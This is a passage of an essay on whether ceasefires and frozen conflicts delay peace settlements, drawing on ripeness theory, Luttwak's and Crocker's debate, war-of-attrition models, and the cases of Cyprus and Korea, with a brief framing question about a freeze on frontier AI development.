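# Whether ceasefires and frozen conflicts delay final peace settlements, and what this suggests about a freeze on frontier AI development

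## What ceasefires and frozen conflicts are, and why they are said to delay peace

A ceasefire stops the fighting in a war, but the dispute behind the war can remain unsettled for decades. The fighting in the Korean War stopped in 1953, and the two Koreas still have no peace treaty. Diplomats often treat a ceasefire as a step towards peace. Some strategists and scholars of war have argued that it can instead delay peace, because armies that stop before either has won, or before both are worn out, lose their main reason to compromise.

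The same worry applies to an agreed freeze on frontier AI development, in which rival developers or states would stop building AI systems more capable than today's most advanced ones. A freeze might give them time to negotiate a lasting agreement, or it might remove the pressure to reach one. There is a much longer record of wars to learn from, though people use the word "ceasefire" for very different things.

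### The terms

*Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025) defines a ceasefire as any arrangement in which at least one party to a conflict commits to stop violence, temporarily or permanently. Some mediators reserve the word for formal agreements with monitoring and a time limit. An arrangement's label is a poor guide to its terms. When the UN Security Council debated the war in Gaza in 2023, its members argued over whether to write "ceasefire", "truce" or "humanitarian pause", and they sought a word everyone could accept rather than the most accurate one. *Ceasefires* therefore sorts ceasefires by what they contain. The first three rows below show its three classes, which also differ in how long they tend to hold.

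| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cessation of hostilities | A promise to stop fighting, without monitoring or other means of securing compliance | The unilateral ceasefires that the FARC guerrillas declared during their talks with Colombia's government |
| Preliminary ceasefire | A ceasefire with compliance mechanisms such as monitoring, made before the parties settle the political issues | The ceasefire between the Philippine government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which an international team monitored while talks went on |
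| Definitive ceasefire | A ceasefire tied to demobilization and to terms on the issue in dispute | The ceasefire that Colombia's government and the FARC signed in 2016, once they had agreed on the main issues |
| Armistice | A formal military agreement that suspends a war without a peace treaty | Korea, 1953 |
| Frozen conflict | A long post-war situation in which large-scale fighting has stopped but the core issue is unresolved and war could return | Transnistria, which broke away from Moldova in the early 1990s |
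| Final settlement | An agreement that resolves the issue over which the parties fought, not only the fighting | The peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, 1979 |

Because a definitive ceasefire usually arrives with a final settlement or as part of one, the argument about delay concerns the other kinds of halt. Most of the research on how ceasefires affect talks comes from civil wars. Clayton and colleagues study only civil wars, and they expect only some of their findings to hold for wars between states, where each army can withdraw to its own territory.

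The term "frozen conflict" came into diplomatic use in the 1990s, mostly for the breakaway regions of the former Soviet Union. In *Between war and peace*, Smetana and Ludvík (2018) defined it as a general category with four criteria. The conflict must be international, though one side may be a de facto state (a territory that governs itself but lacks general international recognition). It must follow a war, which they defined for the dataset they were then preparing as at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months. Its core issue must remain unresolved. Finally, there must be no stable peace, so both sides still regard war as possible and typically train and equip their forces for it.

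Several scholars dislike the word "frozen" because politics and armies keep changing after the front line stops moving. Smetana and Ludvík keep the term but allow for this change. In their account, frozen conflicts thaw from time to time, towards talks or fighting, and usually freeze again. Some end through negotiation. Egypt and Israel fought intermittently from the 1940s and negotiated an end to their conflict in the late 1970s. Others end by force, as the United States' conflict with Iraq did in 2003. Still others wither, as some European border disputes did when the two world wars made them irrelevant. Withering counts against the view that only pressure resolves a conflict, because a halt in fighting gives the conflict time to wither.

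### Ripeness

The political scientist I. William Zartman developed the standard academic account of how pressure produces negotiations. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) calls a conflict ripe when both parties see themselves in a hurting stalemate and both see a way out. A hurting stalemate is a deadlock that neither party can escalate out of and that is painful enough to make both look for an exit. To see a way out, the parties don't need a particular deal in mind, but they must sense that one exists and that the other side is willing to look for it. Ripeness is necessary for serious talks to begin, but it does not guarantee that they begin or succeed.

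El Salvador is one of his clearer cases. In November 1989 the FMLN guerrillas launched the largest offensive of the war and fought their way into the capital. They did not bring down the government or spark a popular uprising, but the army visibly failed to protect the country's elites. Alvaro de Soto, the UN mediator, later said the offensive made negotiation thinkable because it showed each side that it could not win.

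Critics object that people tend to recognise ripeness only afterwards, by whether talks began. Zartman denies that the idea is circular, because an analyst can look for ripeness before any talks start, in casualty figures and in what leaders say about their losses and the other side. But he concedes that the theory cannot be used to predict when a ripe moment will come, or when a party will give up trying to break the deadlock. This is a serious limitation for a mediator who has to decide whether to press for a ceasefire this month. And because Zartman makes the parties' own perception decisive, anyone defending the theory can always explain a side's decision to fight on by saying that it had not perceived the stalemate.

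Zartman (2007), in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, holds that pressure on the parties has to continue once talks are under way, or they may drop out in the hope of winning after all. A ceasefire that makes the stalemate comfortable could then stall talks that had started well. But the pressure need not come from battle. In South Africa between 1990 and 1994, the parties negotiated because they saw a catastrophe coming, not because of the casualties they were taking. More pain can also harden a party, as Zartman thinks American pressure hardened Iran during the hostage crisis that began in 1979.

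### Luttwak's argument and Crocker's reply

The strategist Edward Luttwak made the bluntest case against ceasefires in "Give War a Chance" (*Foreign Affairs*, July/August 1999), written while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo. He starts from the claim that war, though evil, resolves political conflicts when one side wins decisively or all sides exhaust themselves. Either way, he argues, the fighting has to continue until hopes of victory fade, because until then another offensive looks better than a deal.

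An imposed ceasefire interrupts this process. Exhaustion stops building up, and the armies use the pause to recruit, train and re-equip. When the ceasefire breaks down, as Luttwak says it usually does, the war resumes more intensely and lasts longer. His main example is the Arab-Israeli war of 1948–49, which he thinks might have ended within weeks if the Security Council had not ordered two ceasefires that let both sides recover. He says the same of the repeated truces in Bosnia and in Krajina, the region of Croatia where Serbs and Croats fought.

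Luttwak argued that an armistice that holds delays peace in a different way. It protects the weaker side from the consequences of refusing concessions, so that side can keep refusing. He applied this to the Dayton accords, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995. Because no party faced defeat any longer, he argued, none had enough reason to negotiate a lasting settlement, and all would put preparing for the next war ahead of rebuilding.

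Luttwak was about half right. Bosnia's political dispute remains unresolved, and Smetana and Ludvík count it among the frozen conflicts. But the fighting, which he described as suspended only momentarily, has not resumed in three decades. In Zartman's reading, by contrast, a Croatian offensive and NATO bombing had created a hurting stalemate by the autumn of 1995, before Dayton. Whether outsiders cut the war short or brought it to its ripe moment depends on what would have happened if they had stayed away.

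Luttwak allows one large exception. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes forced smaller states to stop fighting to avoid being drawn into a direct clash with each other. He believes that these ceasefires increased the total amount of warfare among the smaller states and that the armistices prolonged their states of war. He still calls both outcomes lesser evils, because the alternative carried a risk of nuclear war. He objects to ceasefires that have these effects without averting a greater danger, which is how he saw the interventions of the 1990s.

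Chester Crocker, who had mediated the agreement over Angola and Namibia as US Assistant Secretary of State for Africa in the 1980s, answered a few months later. He agreed that outsiders had failed badly in Bosnia and Rwanda, but he blamed incompetence rather than intervention itself. He argued that wars often continue even when outsiders leave them alone. Sudan had been at war for most of the previous 45 years, Angola's factions kept wrecking peace initiatives, the conflicts in Kashmir and Sri Lanka dragged on with little outside interference, and Chechens had first taken up arms against Russia in the 1830s. Battle produces a durable peace, he thought, only in unusual conditions, for instance when the victor wins overwhelmingly and then absorbs the loser or treats it with rare generosity. Modern losers tend to have friends who help them resume the fight, and some leaders benefit from war.

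In a published reply, Luttwak conceded the examples. He wrote that war ends itself only by destroying the material and moral resources people need to keep fighting, so how quickly it ends depends on how intense and widespread the fighting is. In civil wars the fighting is usually neither intense nor widespread. Sudan's war was mostly seasonal and confined to parts of the far south, Angola's was mostly localized, and foreign tourists still visited the beaches of southwestern Sri Lanka while the northeast was at war. He claimed Kashmir as partial support for his own argument, since none of the wars between India and Pakistan had lasted long enough to decide anything.

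This protects the theory by narrowing its scope. If a low-intensity war exhausts nobody, a ceasefire has little exhaustion to interrupt, and Luttwak himself describes most civil wars as low-intensity. He also gives no threshold for how intense a war must be, so any war that drags on can be classed as too small after the fact. Critics make the same complaint about ripeness. The wars on Crocker's list later ended in different ways. Angola's government won its war in 2002 and Sri Lanka's in 2009, as Luttwak might have expected. Sudan's north-south war ended in a negotiated agreement in 2005, after a series of ceasefires that Clayton and colleagues trace from the Nuba Mountains onwards.

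### Three claims that people run together

"Ceasefires delay peace" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own comparison with the same war minus the halt.

- A halt lowers the chance, in any given year, that the parties reach a final settlement. The comparison is with the yearly chance if they had gone on fighting.
- A halt increases the total amount of fighting. Here the comparison is with all the violence that the uninterrupted war would still have caused before it ended.
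- A halt worsens the final terms. The comparison is with the terms that the uninterrupted war would have produced, and one has to say for whom they are worse.

A ceasefire can delay a settlement and still reduce the total number of deaths. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ongoing war has a 10% chance of settlement each year and that a ceasefire halves it to 5%. The average wait for a settlement doubles from 10 years to 20, and the chance that the conflict is still unsettled after 30 years rises from about 4% to about 21%. But if the war would have killed 5,000 people a year, and 100 a year die under the ceasefire, the expected number of deaths before a settlement falls from 50,000 to 2,000.

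If Luttwak is right about the ceasefires of 1948–49, they are evidence that a halt can add to the fighting. He uses Dayton as evidence for a different claim, that a halt removes the incentive to settle. He grants that uninterrupted war in Bosnia would have caused more suffering and an outcome unjust from one perspective or another, and claims only that the outcome would have been more stable. He also counts conquest as a way to peace. A final settlement is an agreement, so a war that ends in conquest may never produce one. Continued fighting will therefore look less effective in a study that counts only agreements than in one that counts every ending.

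We cannot observe how the same war would have gone without a ceasefire. Korea's dispute has lasted more than seventy years, but that alone is little evidence that the armistice delayed peace, since without it the dispute might have lasted as long and killed many more people. Comparing wars that had ceasefires with wars that did not is of limited help because of what statisticians call a selection effect. Ceasefires do not occur at random, and if outsiders press hardest for them in the most intractable wars, a simple comparison will make ceasefires appear to cause a difficulty that was already there.

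It therefore helps to know how a halt could slow a settlement in the first place. Clayton and colleagues collect several mechanisms from earlier research, and they note that long-term ceasefires which manage a conflict without resolving it have occurred in about a third of separatist conflicts since 1989. The case for delay rests mainly on four effects:

- Stopping the violence lowers the cost of having no agreement, so leaders can put off painful concessions.
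- Battles reveal how strong and how determined each side is, and without them both may go on overrating what they could win.
- Officials, traders and smugglers build careers and incomes on the unresolved situation and then have reason to preserve it.
- Military strength shifts during the pause, which tempts the rising side to wait for better terms and creates a commitment problem, because it cannot credibly promise to keep a deal once its position improves.

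Costs and information change as soon as the fighting stops. Vested interests and shifts in strength usually take years to develop, so they matter far more in a frozen conflict than in a two-week truce.

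## How a ceasefire lowers the cost of not settling, and the case of Cyprus

A ceasefire reduces the harm of having no agreement but leaves the dispute unresolved. Each side still wants the settlement that favours it, and both can now wait more easily, hoping the other gives in first.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

Game theorists call such a contest a war of attrition, even when there is no fighting. Biologists built the first models, which economists later used to study lobbying and rival firms that each hope the other will leave a market. In the simplest version, there are two possible settlements, and each side prefers a different one. A side gains V from getting its preferred settlement instead of the other one. Each side loses c for every year without a settlement. The contest ends when one side accepts the settlement that the other prefers.

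In *Wars of Attrition* (2004), the economist Jonathan Levin works out how long that should take. A side that holds out for another month bears a month's share of c, and gains V if the other side gives in during that month. If the expected gain were larger than the month's cost, the side would certainly hold out. If it were smaller, the side would give in immediately. In a drawn-out standoff of uncertain length the two must therefore be equal, which happens when the other side concedes at a yearly rate of c/V. By the same reasoning, the first side also concedes at c/V, so the standoff ends at a rate of 2c/V a year and the expected wait is V/(2c) years.

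The table puts invented numbers into this formula, with V set at 60.

| Situation | Yearly cost to each side (c) | Yearly rate at which each side concedes | Expected wait | Chance of no settlement after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 10 | 1/6 | 3 years | Under 0.01% |
| Ceasefire with no risk of renewed war | 2 | 1/30 | 15 years | 14% |
| Ceasefire with a 2% yearly risk of a war that would cost each side 100 | 4 | 1/15 | 7.5 years | 2% |

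In the last row, the risk of war adds 2 to the yearly cost, because 2% of 100 is 2. A shaky ceasefire therefore keeps more pressure on the parties to settle than a secure one. A peacekeeping force that removed the risk would double the expected wait, from 7.5 years to 15.

The yearly cost multiplied by the expected wait is 30 in every row. In this model, the two sides gain nothing from the ceasefire in the long run, because the longer wait cancels the whole saving. But c covers only the costs that leaders consider when deciding. If a ceasefire reduces yearly deaths by a larger factor than it lengthens the wait, it still saves lives overall, as in the earlier example of a war that killed 5,000 people a year.

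All of this is an illustration that rests on strong assumptions. The two sides have the same stakes and the same costs, both know it, and nothing changes over the years. They can't split the difference, and they don't discount the future. A renewed war is a fixed loss, after which the same standoff resumes.

The theory itself is also open to question, because the same contest has another solution, in which one side expects the other never to give in and so concedes on the first day. In that case, a ceasefire would delay nothing. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, showed that such lopsided solutions, in which neither side leaves its choice to chance, always exist. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, found that the kind of solution behind the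 c/V formula disappears if the costs of holding out fluctuate at random and the two sides would get different payoffs from quitting.

Levin partly fixes this by adding a small chance that the other side will never concede, whatever the cost. His amended model has a single solution, in which the rate of concession is still c/V. After enough time, though, everyone who was ever going to concede has done so, and a standoff that is still going will never end. If each side gives the other a 5% chance of never conceding, that point arrives after 18 years at a yearly cost of 10 and after 90 years at a yearly cost of 2. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that richer kinds of private information usually bring back a continuum of solutions. So it is plausible that a lower cost of waiting leads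 to longer waits, but the formula is unsuitable for forecasting how many years a real conflict will last.

### Why parties bargain harder over a lasting deal

The stake V depends on how long the settlement will last. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) modelled two states that first hold out over which of two deals to adopt and then have to keep to the one they chose. He had trade and arms control in mind, not ceasefires, but his model involves the same waiting contest. He too concludes that standoffs are less likely when going without an agreement harms the parties a lot relative to the value of what they are fighting over.

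He also finds, less obviously, that parties bargain harder over a deal the longer it will bind them. In one of his examples, leaders who discount the future by 10% a year reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. At a 5% discount rate, his formula gives a chance of about 39%, and the expected wait doubles from one year to two. A leader who cares more about the future values a better deal more and loses less by waiting for it.

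The earlier numbers show the same effect. Suppose V = 60 stands for an advantage worth 6 a year for ten years. If the settlement will last thirty years instead, V rises to 180, and the expected wait under a ceasefire with a yearly cost of 2 rises from 15 years to 45. This may be partly why enemies who can't agree on a constitution still sign one truce after another, since a truce that expires in a month isn't worth years of holding out.

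Making the final settlement less durable would not easily solve this problem. Fearon points out that if the parties expect a deal to collapse, they have no reason to negotiate seriously over it. But the monitoring and guarantees that make a settlement believable also give the parties more to gain or lose from its wording.

Fearon openly discusses the weakest part of his model, which is that it allows only two deals. Real negotiators can usually propose something in between, and in models where they can do so freely and know each other's interests, they typically agree at once. Under special conditions, which include one side making all the offers and only the other having private information, agreement even comes faster when delay is easier to bear, the reverse of his result. Fearon thinks long standoffs can still occur when compromise is possible, because a tough party uses delay to prove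 that it is tough. The easier delay is to bear, the longer that party must hold out to prove it.

### Evidence that a ceasefire lowers costs

The mechanism works only if a halt in the fighting makes life without a settlement noticeably easier. Armand, Marending and Vysotskaya (2023) tested this in *Windows of peace*, a working paper from the UN University's development economics institute (UNU-WIDER). They studied 1,547 ceasefires in 62 countries between 1993 and 2017, using satellite measurements of light at night, which economists use as a rough gauge of economic activity. They divided the world into squares one degree of latitude and longitude across and looked for a jump in light in the affected squares when each ceasefire took effect.

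In areas where the signatories had a history of fighting, light at night rose by about 5%. The share of these areas with any violence fell by 4.6% relative to its average around the ceasefire, and by 12.4% in places where fighting was recent. The rise in light came mainly from areas with no recent fighting, where light rose by 5.5%, rather than from the places where violence fell most. People there may have reopened shops and started travelling because they expected to be safe. Armand and colleagues found no increase in foreign-funded development projects or UN peace missions that could account for the change.

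This is decent evidence that a halt quickly lowers the cost of not settling. It doesn't support a reduction anywhere near the four-fifths in the worked example, because the economic gain was small and temporary. Night lights are also a much worse measure of what a leader risks by refusing a deal than of what a region earns. About three-quarters of the ceasefires were only promises to stop fighting, with no compliance mechanism, so the average is a poor guide to a halt that lasts for decades. Armand and colleagues mention the 1974 Cyprus ceasefire as one of the minority that stopped the violence for a long time.

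### Cyprus from 1964 to 2026

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 under a constitution that shared power between the Greek Cypriot majority and the Turkish Cypriot minority. Britain, Greece and Turkey acted as guarantors. The arrangement broke down in December 1963. Fighting between the two communities killed several hundred people over the following months, and many Turkish Cypriots retreated into enclaves. UN peacekeepers arrived in March 1964 and are still there.

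In *Peacekeeping*, the political scientists J. Michael Greig and Diehl treat Cyprus as a clear case of a ceasefire reducing the pressure to settle. In their view, the peacekeepers did much to stop the violence between the communities, and so weakened the incentive for either community, or for Greece and Turkey, which backed them, to make concessions. The first decade of peacekeeping fits this fairly well. The Greek Cypriots were running the internationally recognised government alone and could tolerate the situation. The two communities negotiated from 1968 to 1974 over how much self-government the Turkish Cypriots should have, without reaching a settlement.

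Waiting then proved far more dangerous than it had looked. On 15 July 1974 the military regime in Athens backed a coup against the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, aiming to unite the island with Greece. Turkey landed troops five days later. It calls this a lawful intervention by a guarantor, while Greek Cypriots and most governments call it an invasion. The parties agreed a ceasefire on 22 July and held talks in Geneva, but Turkey used the pause to bring in more troops and launched a second offensive when the talks failed in mid-August. By the time the fighting stopped on 16 August, Turkey held more than a third of the island and thousands of people had died. Most Greek Cypriots fled the north, and most Turkish Cypriots left the south. In 1983 the north declared itself an independent state, which only Turkey recognises.

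The two sides came closest to a settlement thirty years after the war. In April 2004 both communities voted on a plan by the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, for a federation of two constituent states. About 65% of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted it, but about 76% of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. The plan needed a majority in both communities, so it failed. A week later Cyprus joined the European Union. In principle the whole island is a member, but EU law does not apply in the north.

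The next serious attempt ended at Crans-Montana, Switzerland, in July 2017. The leaders had narrowed many of their differences over how a federation would work, but they and the guarantor powers failed to agree on whether Turkey would keep a right to intervene and when its troops would leave. Each side blames the other for the collapse.

Formal negotiations have not resumed since. The current leaders, Nikos Christodoulides for the Greek Cypriots and Tufan Erhürman for the Turkish Cypriots, spent much of their time in 2026 on crossing points. Nine crossings have operated since the line opened in 2003, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief to host Cypriot leaders in New York* (2026), and an earlier agreement to open four more produced no new crossings. On 9 November they agreed to open two once workers have built a connecting road. They met again on 24 November but made no substantial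 progress on further crossings. They did not discuss clearing mines, the Cypriot newspaper Politis reported in *Τελευταία προσπάθεια για πρόοδο* (2026).

There has been even less progress on the larger issues. In October Erhürman turned down a Greek Cypriot offer to place Varosha, a district of Famagusta that Turkish forces closed off in 1974, under UN administration. In return, Turkish Cypriots would have gained direct trade with the EU through Famagusta's port, under EU control. Erhürman called the exchange unbalanced, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN envoy returns to Cyprus to revive efforts*. Christodoulides wants negotiations to restart from where they stopped at Crans-Montana, while Erhürman wants success to be certain before the next large conference begins. As of the end of November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was due to host both men in New York on 10 December. A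 wider conference with the guarantor powers would most likely have to wait until after he left office at the end of the year, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides, Erhurman, Guterres to meet next week* (2026).

### How much the low cost of waiting explains

If the leaders can spend a year on two road crossings, the dispute is clearly not hurting them much. The retired American ambassador Dennis Jett argues in *Why Peacekeeping Does Not Promote Peace* that a leader who signs a compromise risks losing power to critics who say he gave away the nation's land, while a leader who leaves the conflict alone loses nothing. He adds that peacekeepers make it even easier to leave the conflict alone.

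But Jett also believes that peacekeepers can't stop a country that has decided to go to war. His two views partly conflict, because peacekeepers who can't prevent war don't do much to make waiting safe. Cyprus in 1974 supports the second view. The UN force had been on the island for ten years, but it was far too small to hold off the Turkish army and had no mandate to try. Anyone who had relied on it to make the deadlock safe was wrong. The cost mechanism can still explain the failed talks of 1968 to 1974 if the leaders believed that war was unlikely, because people base decisions on the costs they expect. But that explanation is harder to test, because we would need to know what the leaders believed at the time.

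It seems doubtful that the peacekeepers have made the lack of a settlement tolerable since 1974. By Jett's figures, the UN force had about 1,000 people in early 2023. Turkey keeps tens of thousands of troops in the north. The Greek Cypriots have no realistic prospect of retaking the territory, Turkey already holds what it took, and the two populations no longer live among each other. If the UN left tomorrow, the ceasefire line would probably hold for those reasons, and the pressure to settle might not rise by much.

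The periods of greatest violence didn't produce a settlement either. The fighting of 1963–64 led to separation, and the Geneva talks broke down in the middle of a war, when failing to settle was doing the most harm. The two sides came closest to an agreement in 2004 and 2017, after decades of quiet. This counts against the idea that more fighting would have settled Cyprus. So does the lack of a treaty more than fifty years after Turkey won a fairly decisive military victory, which is one of Luttwak's two routes to peace.

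EU accession explains the 2004 vote better than the ceasefire does. In December 1999 EU leaders declared that a settlement would not be a precondition for Cyprus to join, and the accession treaty was signed and ratified well before the referendums. Greek Cypriots could therefore vote no and still be in the EU a week later. Turkish Cypriots had much more to lose, because a no from either side would leave them outside EU law, in an unrecognised state with a weak economy. Tens of thousands of them had demonstrated for a settlement and EU membership in the winter of 2002–03.

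This fits the cost mechanism rather well. In the version of Fearon's model where neither side knows how much the other loses from deadlock, the side that loses less holds out longer, and the Greek Cypriots were that side. (The simplest model fits the case badly. In it, how quickly a side concedes depends on the other side's losses, so reducing the Greek Cypriots' losses from deadlock would make the *Turkish* Cypriots concede more slowly.) But EU accession, rather than the ceasefire, had reduced what the Greek Cypriots stood to lose by voting no. The ceasefire contributed indirectly, since the EU would hardly have admitted a country at war.

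Outsiders could therefore have discouraged refusal without using force. If the EU had made membership conditional on a settlement, Greek Cypriots could not have rejected one and still joined. The serious objection at the time was that such a condition would have given Turkey and the Turkish Cypriot leadership a veto over Cyprus's membership. Greece also threatened to block the EU's whole eastward enlargement if Cyprus was left out.

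Even in 2004, the mild consequences of voting no were only part of the reason Greek Cypriots rejected the plan. Many also disliked its terms, above all that some Turkish troops would stay and that Turkey would keep its rights as a guarantor. Some of them would have voted no even if rejection had hurt them more. The same issues returned at Crans-Montana, where the Greek Cypriots wanted protection from Turkey and the Turkish Cypriots wanted protection from the Greek Cypriot majority. A tolerable deadlock helps to explain why both sides could leave those talks without a settlement, but not why they disagreed.

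### Lives saved and the missing settlement

The conflict killed thousands of people in about a month in the summer of 1974, but it has killed very few since that August. In 1996, an unusually violent year, clashes and shootings around the buffer zone killed a handful of people. Jett's table lists 183 deaths among the peacekeepers since 1964, including those from accidents and illness.

We can't estimate how many lives the ceasefire saved by extending that month's death rate over fifty years. By mid-August Turkey had reached the line it still holds, and the Greek Cypriots couldn't push it back, so the fighting might have died down even without a formal ceasefire. It might also have spread to the rest of the island, or turned into a war between Greece and Turkey, both members of NATO. If the ceasefire prevented even one more round of fighting on the scale of 1974, it saved thousands of lives.

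The deadlock has also done harm, though of a different kind. Families on both sides lost homes and land, and many who fled in 1974 have died without returning. Turkish Cypriots have spent more than forty years in a state that almost no country recognises. The UN force costs $58.6 million a year, by Jett's figures. These losses would be a stronger argument against the ceasefire if there were good reason to think that continued war would have brought a settlement by now, but nothing in the island's history suggests that it would have. The 1974 war itself made a settlement harder to agree. Before it, the two communities argued about local self-government within one state. Since then they have argued about a federation of two zones, and in recent years Turkey has pressed for two separate states.

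## How a ceasefire interrupts what fighting reveals, and the case of Korea

Another argument against early ceasefires is that fighting may show the two sides their real chances of winning. If they went to war because each overrated its chances, an early ceasefire may leave both overconfident.

### Why fighting can make a deal possible

War costs both sides lives and money, so there should usually be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to find one. The first is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and willingness to fight that the enemy doesn't, and they can't simply tell the enemy, because a weak state would also claim to be strong. The second is the commitment problem, where a side may later have reason to break a deal.

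Political scientists went on to use the idea of private information to explain war as a process of learning. R. Harrison Wagner argued in 2000 that fighting reveals things that bargaining alone cannot. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models two states that take turns making offers and fight a battle whenever one refuses. They stop once they have learned enough about each other to agree on terms. They can do this without agreeing on who would win, as long as they roughly agree on how likely each outcome is. This helps explain why most wars end well before either army collapses.

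An example with invented numbers shows how a halt can interfere with what fighting reveals. Countries A and B are fighting over territory worth 100 to each, and fighting to the end would cost each 15. B is strong and knows it has a 70% chance of winning the war. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak. Against a weak B, A would win 70% of battles and have an 80% chance of winning the war. Against a strong B, both figures would be 30%. Each side refuses any deal worth less than it expects to get by fighting on.

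| Battles A has lost | A's belief that B is weak | A's estimate of its chance of winning the war | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 70% | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| 1 | 63% | 62% | 47 | 55 | 102 |
| 2 | 42% | 51% | 36 | 55 | 91 |
| 3 | 24% | 42% | 27 | 55 | 82 |

The two sides have only 100 to share, so they cannot reach a deal while their combined minimum demands exceed that. A ceasefire after the first battle would leave those demands too high. After a second defeat, any split that gives A between 36 and 45 would leave both sides better off than fighting on.

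The example assumes that battles change only what A believes, and that A keeps losing. But a battle can also mislead A. Even against a strong B, A has a 30% chance of winning the first battle, and a win would raise its belief that B is weak to 90%. The two sides would then be further from a deal than when they started.

For this reason Slantchev thinks the enemy's behaviour in negotiations often reveals more than the battlefield does. In the example, a weak B would gain by accepting an offer of 10, so if B refuses and goes on fighting, A has good reason to think B is strong. The refusal is convincing only because B has to endure more fighting. During a ceasefire a weak B could refuse with little harm to itself, so A would learn much less from a refusal. But Slantchev also suggests that governments may avoid talks during a war because talks reveal so much, which would be a reason to leave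 diplomacy until after an armistice.

A conflict that stays frozen for decades is harder to explain with this account. Suppose the ceasefire comes after one battle and leaves each side with 50. B expects 55 from resuming the war, so it should attack. The account therefore predicts that the ceasefire will collapse, which fits Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen's finding that ceasefires imposed by outsiders are more fragile.

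If the ceasefire holds anyway, something else must be making war unattractive. Suppose each side has an ally that would join a new war, which raises each side's expected losses from 15 to 40. A would now prefer any share above 22 to war, and B any share above 30. Both would prefer many possible deals to war, even though they still disagree as much about who would win. But each side can keep its 50 by doing nothing, so it has little reason to sign a treaty that gives it less. The obstacle is then that waiting does little harm to either side, as in Cyprus, and the disagreement about strength matters much less.

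### When more fighting reveals little

Once a front is static, another battle for the same hill mostly confirms that neither army can break through. The two sides may still disagree about which will tire first. Fighting can settle that, but only slowly, because each side has to keep suffering losses to show that it can bear them.

Outsiders can sometimes provide information with far less harm than fighting does. A mediator can privately ask each side what it would accept, and satellite images can show each side how many troops the other has. This works only if the parties believe what they are told, and they may not believe a mediator who badly wants an agreement.

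Other wars persist because of commitment problems, even when both sides have a good idea of who would win. A government that expects its enemy to grow stronger and then break the deal needs a guarantee, or some change that makes breaking the deal less attractive, rather than better information about today's battlefield. More fighting helps only if it brings about such a change.

It's also unclear that learning leads to concessions. *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (2011) models a war in which the two sides can make offers whenever they like instead of taking turns. Each side holds to extreme demands for much of the war, hoping the other will give in, even though their uncertainty keeps falling. Slantchev (2006) also had to correct a mistake in his own proof that the delay lasts just long enough for the private information to come out. The general idea that fighting can bring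 expectations together is more secure than any model's prediction of when a deal will follow.

### Min's evidence from two centuries of war

In *Words of War* (2025), Eric Min compared fighting and negotiation in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For each day of each war, he recorded whether the sides were negotiating and how far recent battles had favoured one of them. He calls talks sincere if the participants want an agreement, and insincere if at least one side uses them for something else, such as gaining time to bring up troops or making the enemy look unreasonable.

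Min's main finding is that talks are more likely to end the fighting when recent battles clearly favour one side. Before 1945, a one-unit increase in his measure of battlefield imbalance raised the chance that talks would begin by 15% and the chance that they would end the war by 27%. After 1945, the imbalance no longer reliably predicted when talks would begin, but a one-unit increase still more than doubled the chance that they would end the war, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to over 300%.

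Min attributes the change to pressure from outsiders, who prompted 23% of negotiations before 1945 and 67% afterwards. When the warring states arranged talks themselves, the war was about twelve times as likely to end as on a day without talks, but only about three times as likely when outsiders prompted the talks. Min concludes that outside pressure brings states into talks before they are ready to settle.

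This gap could instead arise if outsiders intervene mainly in the most difficult wars. Min checked this for wars since 1945 and found that outsiders often step in early and are no more likely to do so when the stakes are high, which makes this explanation less likely. But states presumably arrange their own talks when they are already close to settling, which would also make those talks look more effective than the ones outsiders prompt. And because Min can't observe intentions in 92 wars, he largely infers sincerity from whether the talks ended the war.

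Min found that in the sixty days after talks failed, the fighting tended to shift in favour of the country that had been attacked first, especially after a war's first failed round. He attributes this to the talks giving that country time to mobilise. Luttwak makes a similar argument about ceasefires, but only about 9% of Min's negotiations took place alongside one, so Min's finding is indirect evidence for Luttwak's argument.

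Min's results also conflict with part of Zartman's account of ripeness. Zartman expects serious talks to begin in a hurting stalemate, while Min finds that clear movement on the battlefield predicts negotiation better than stagnation does. But Min counts an end to the fighting as a success, even if it is an armistice that leaves the dispute behind the war unresolved, so his results cannot show whether continued fighting makes a final settlement more likely.

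### Korea from 1950 to 1953

The Soviet Union and the United States divided Korea at the 38th parallel in 1945, after 35 years of Japanese rule. By 1948 each half had a government that claimed the whole peninsula. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 and soon drove the South Korean and American forces back to the area around Busan, in the southeast. In September the American-led United Nations Command (UNC) landed at Incheon and advanced north towards the Chinese border. China sent in more than 300,000 troops, who pushed the UNC back and captured Seoul. The UNC retook the city in the spring, and by June 1951 the front had settled near the 38th parallel.

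The first year of the war fits the idea of learning by fighting quite well. Each side had come close to victory and then lost most of what it had gained. By mid-1951, according to Min, leaders on both sides had privately concluded that neither could win outright, but neither side wanted to look weak by asking for talks. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, had argued against asking in December 1950 for that reason, and in June 1951 Mao Zedong wrote that China should wait for the other side to ask. On 23 June the Soviet delegate to the UN, Jacob Malik, called for a ceasefire in a radio broadcast, which gave both sides a way to begin talks without proposing them.

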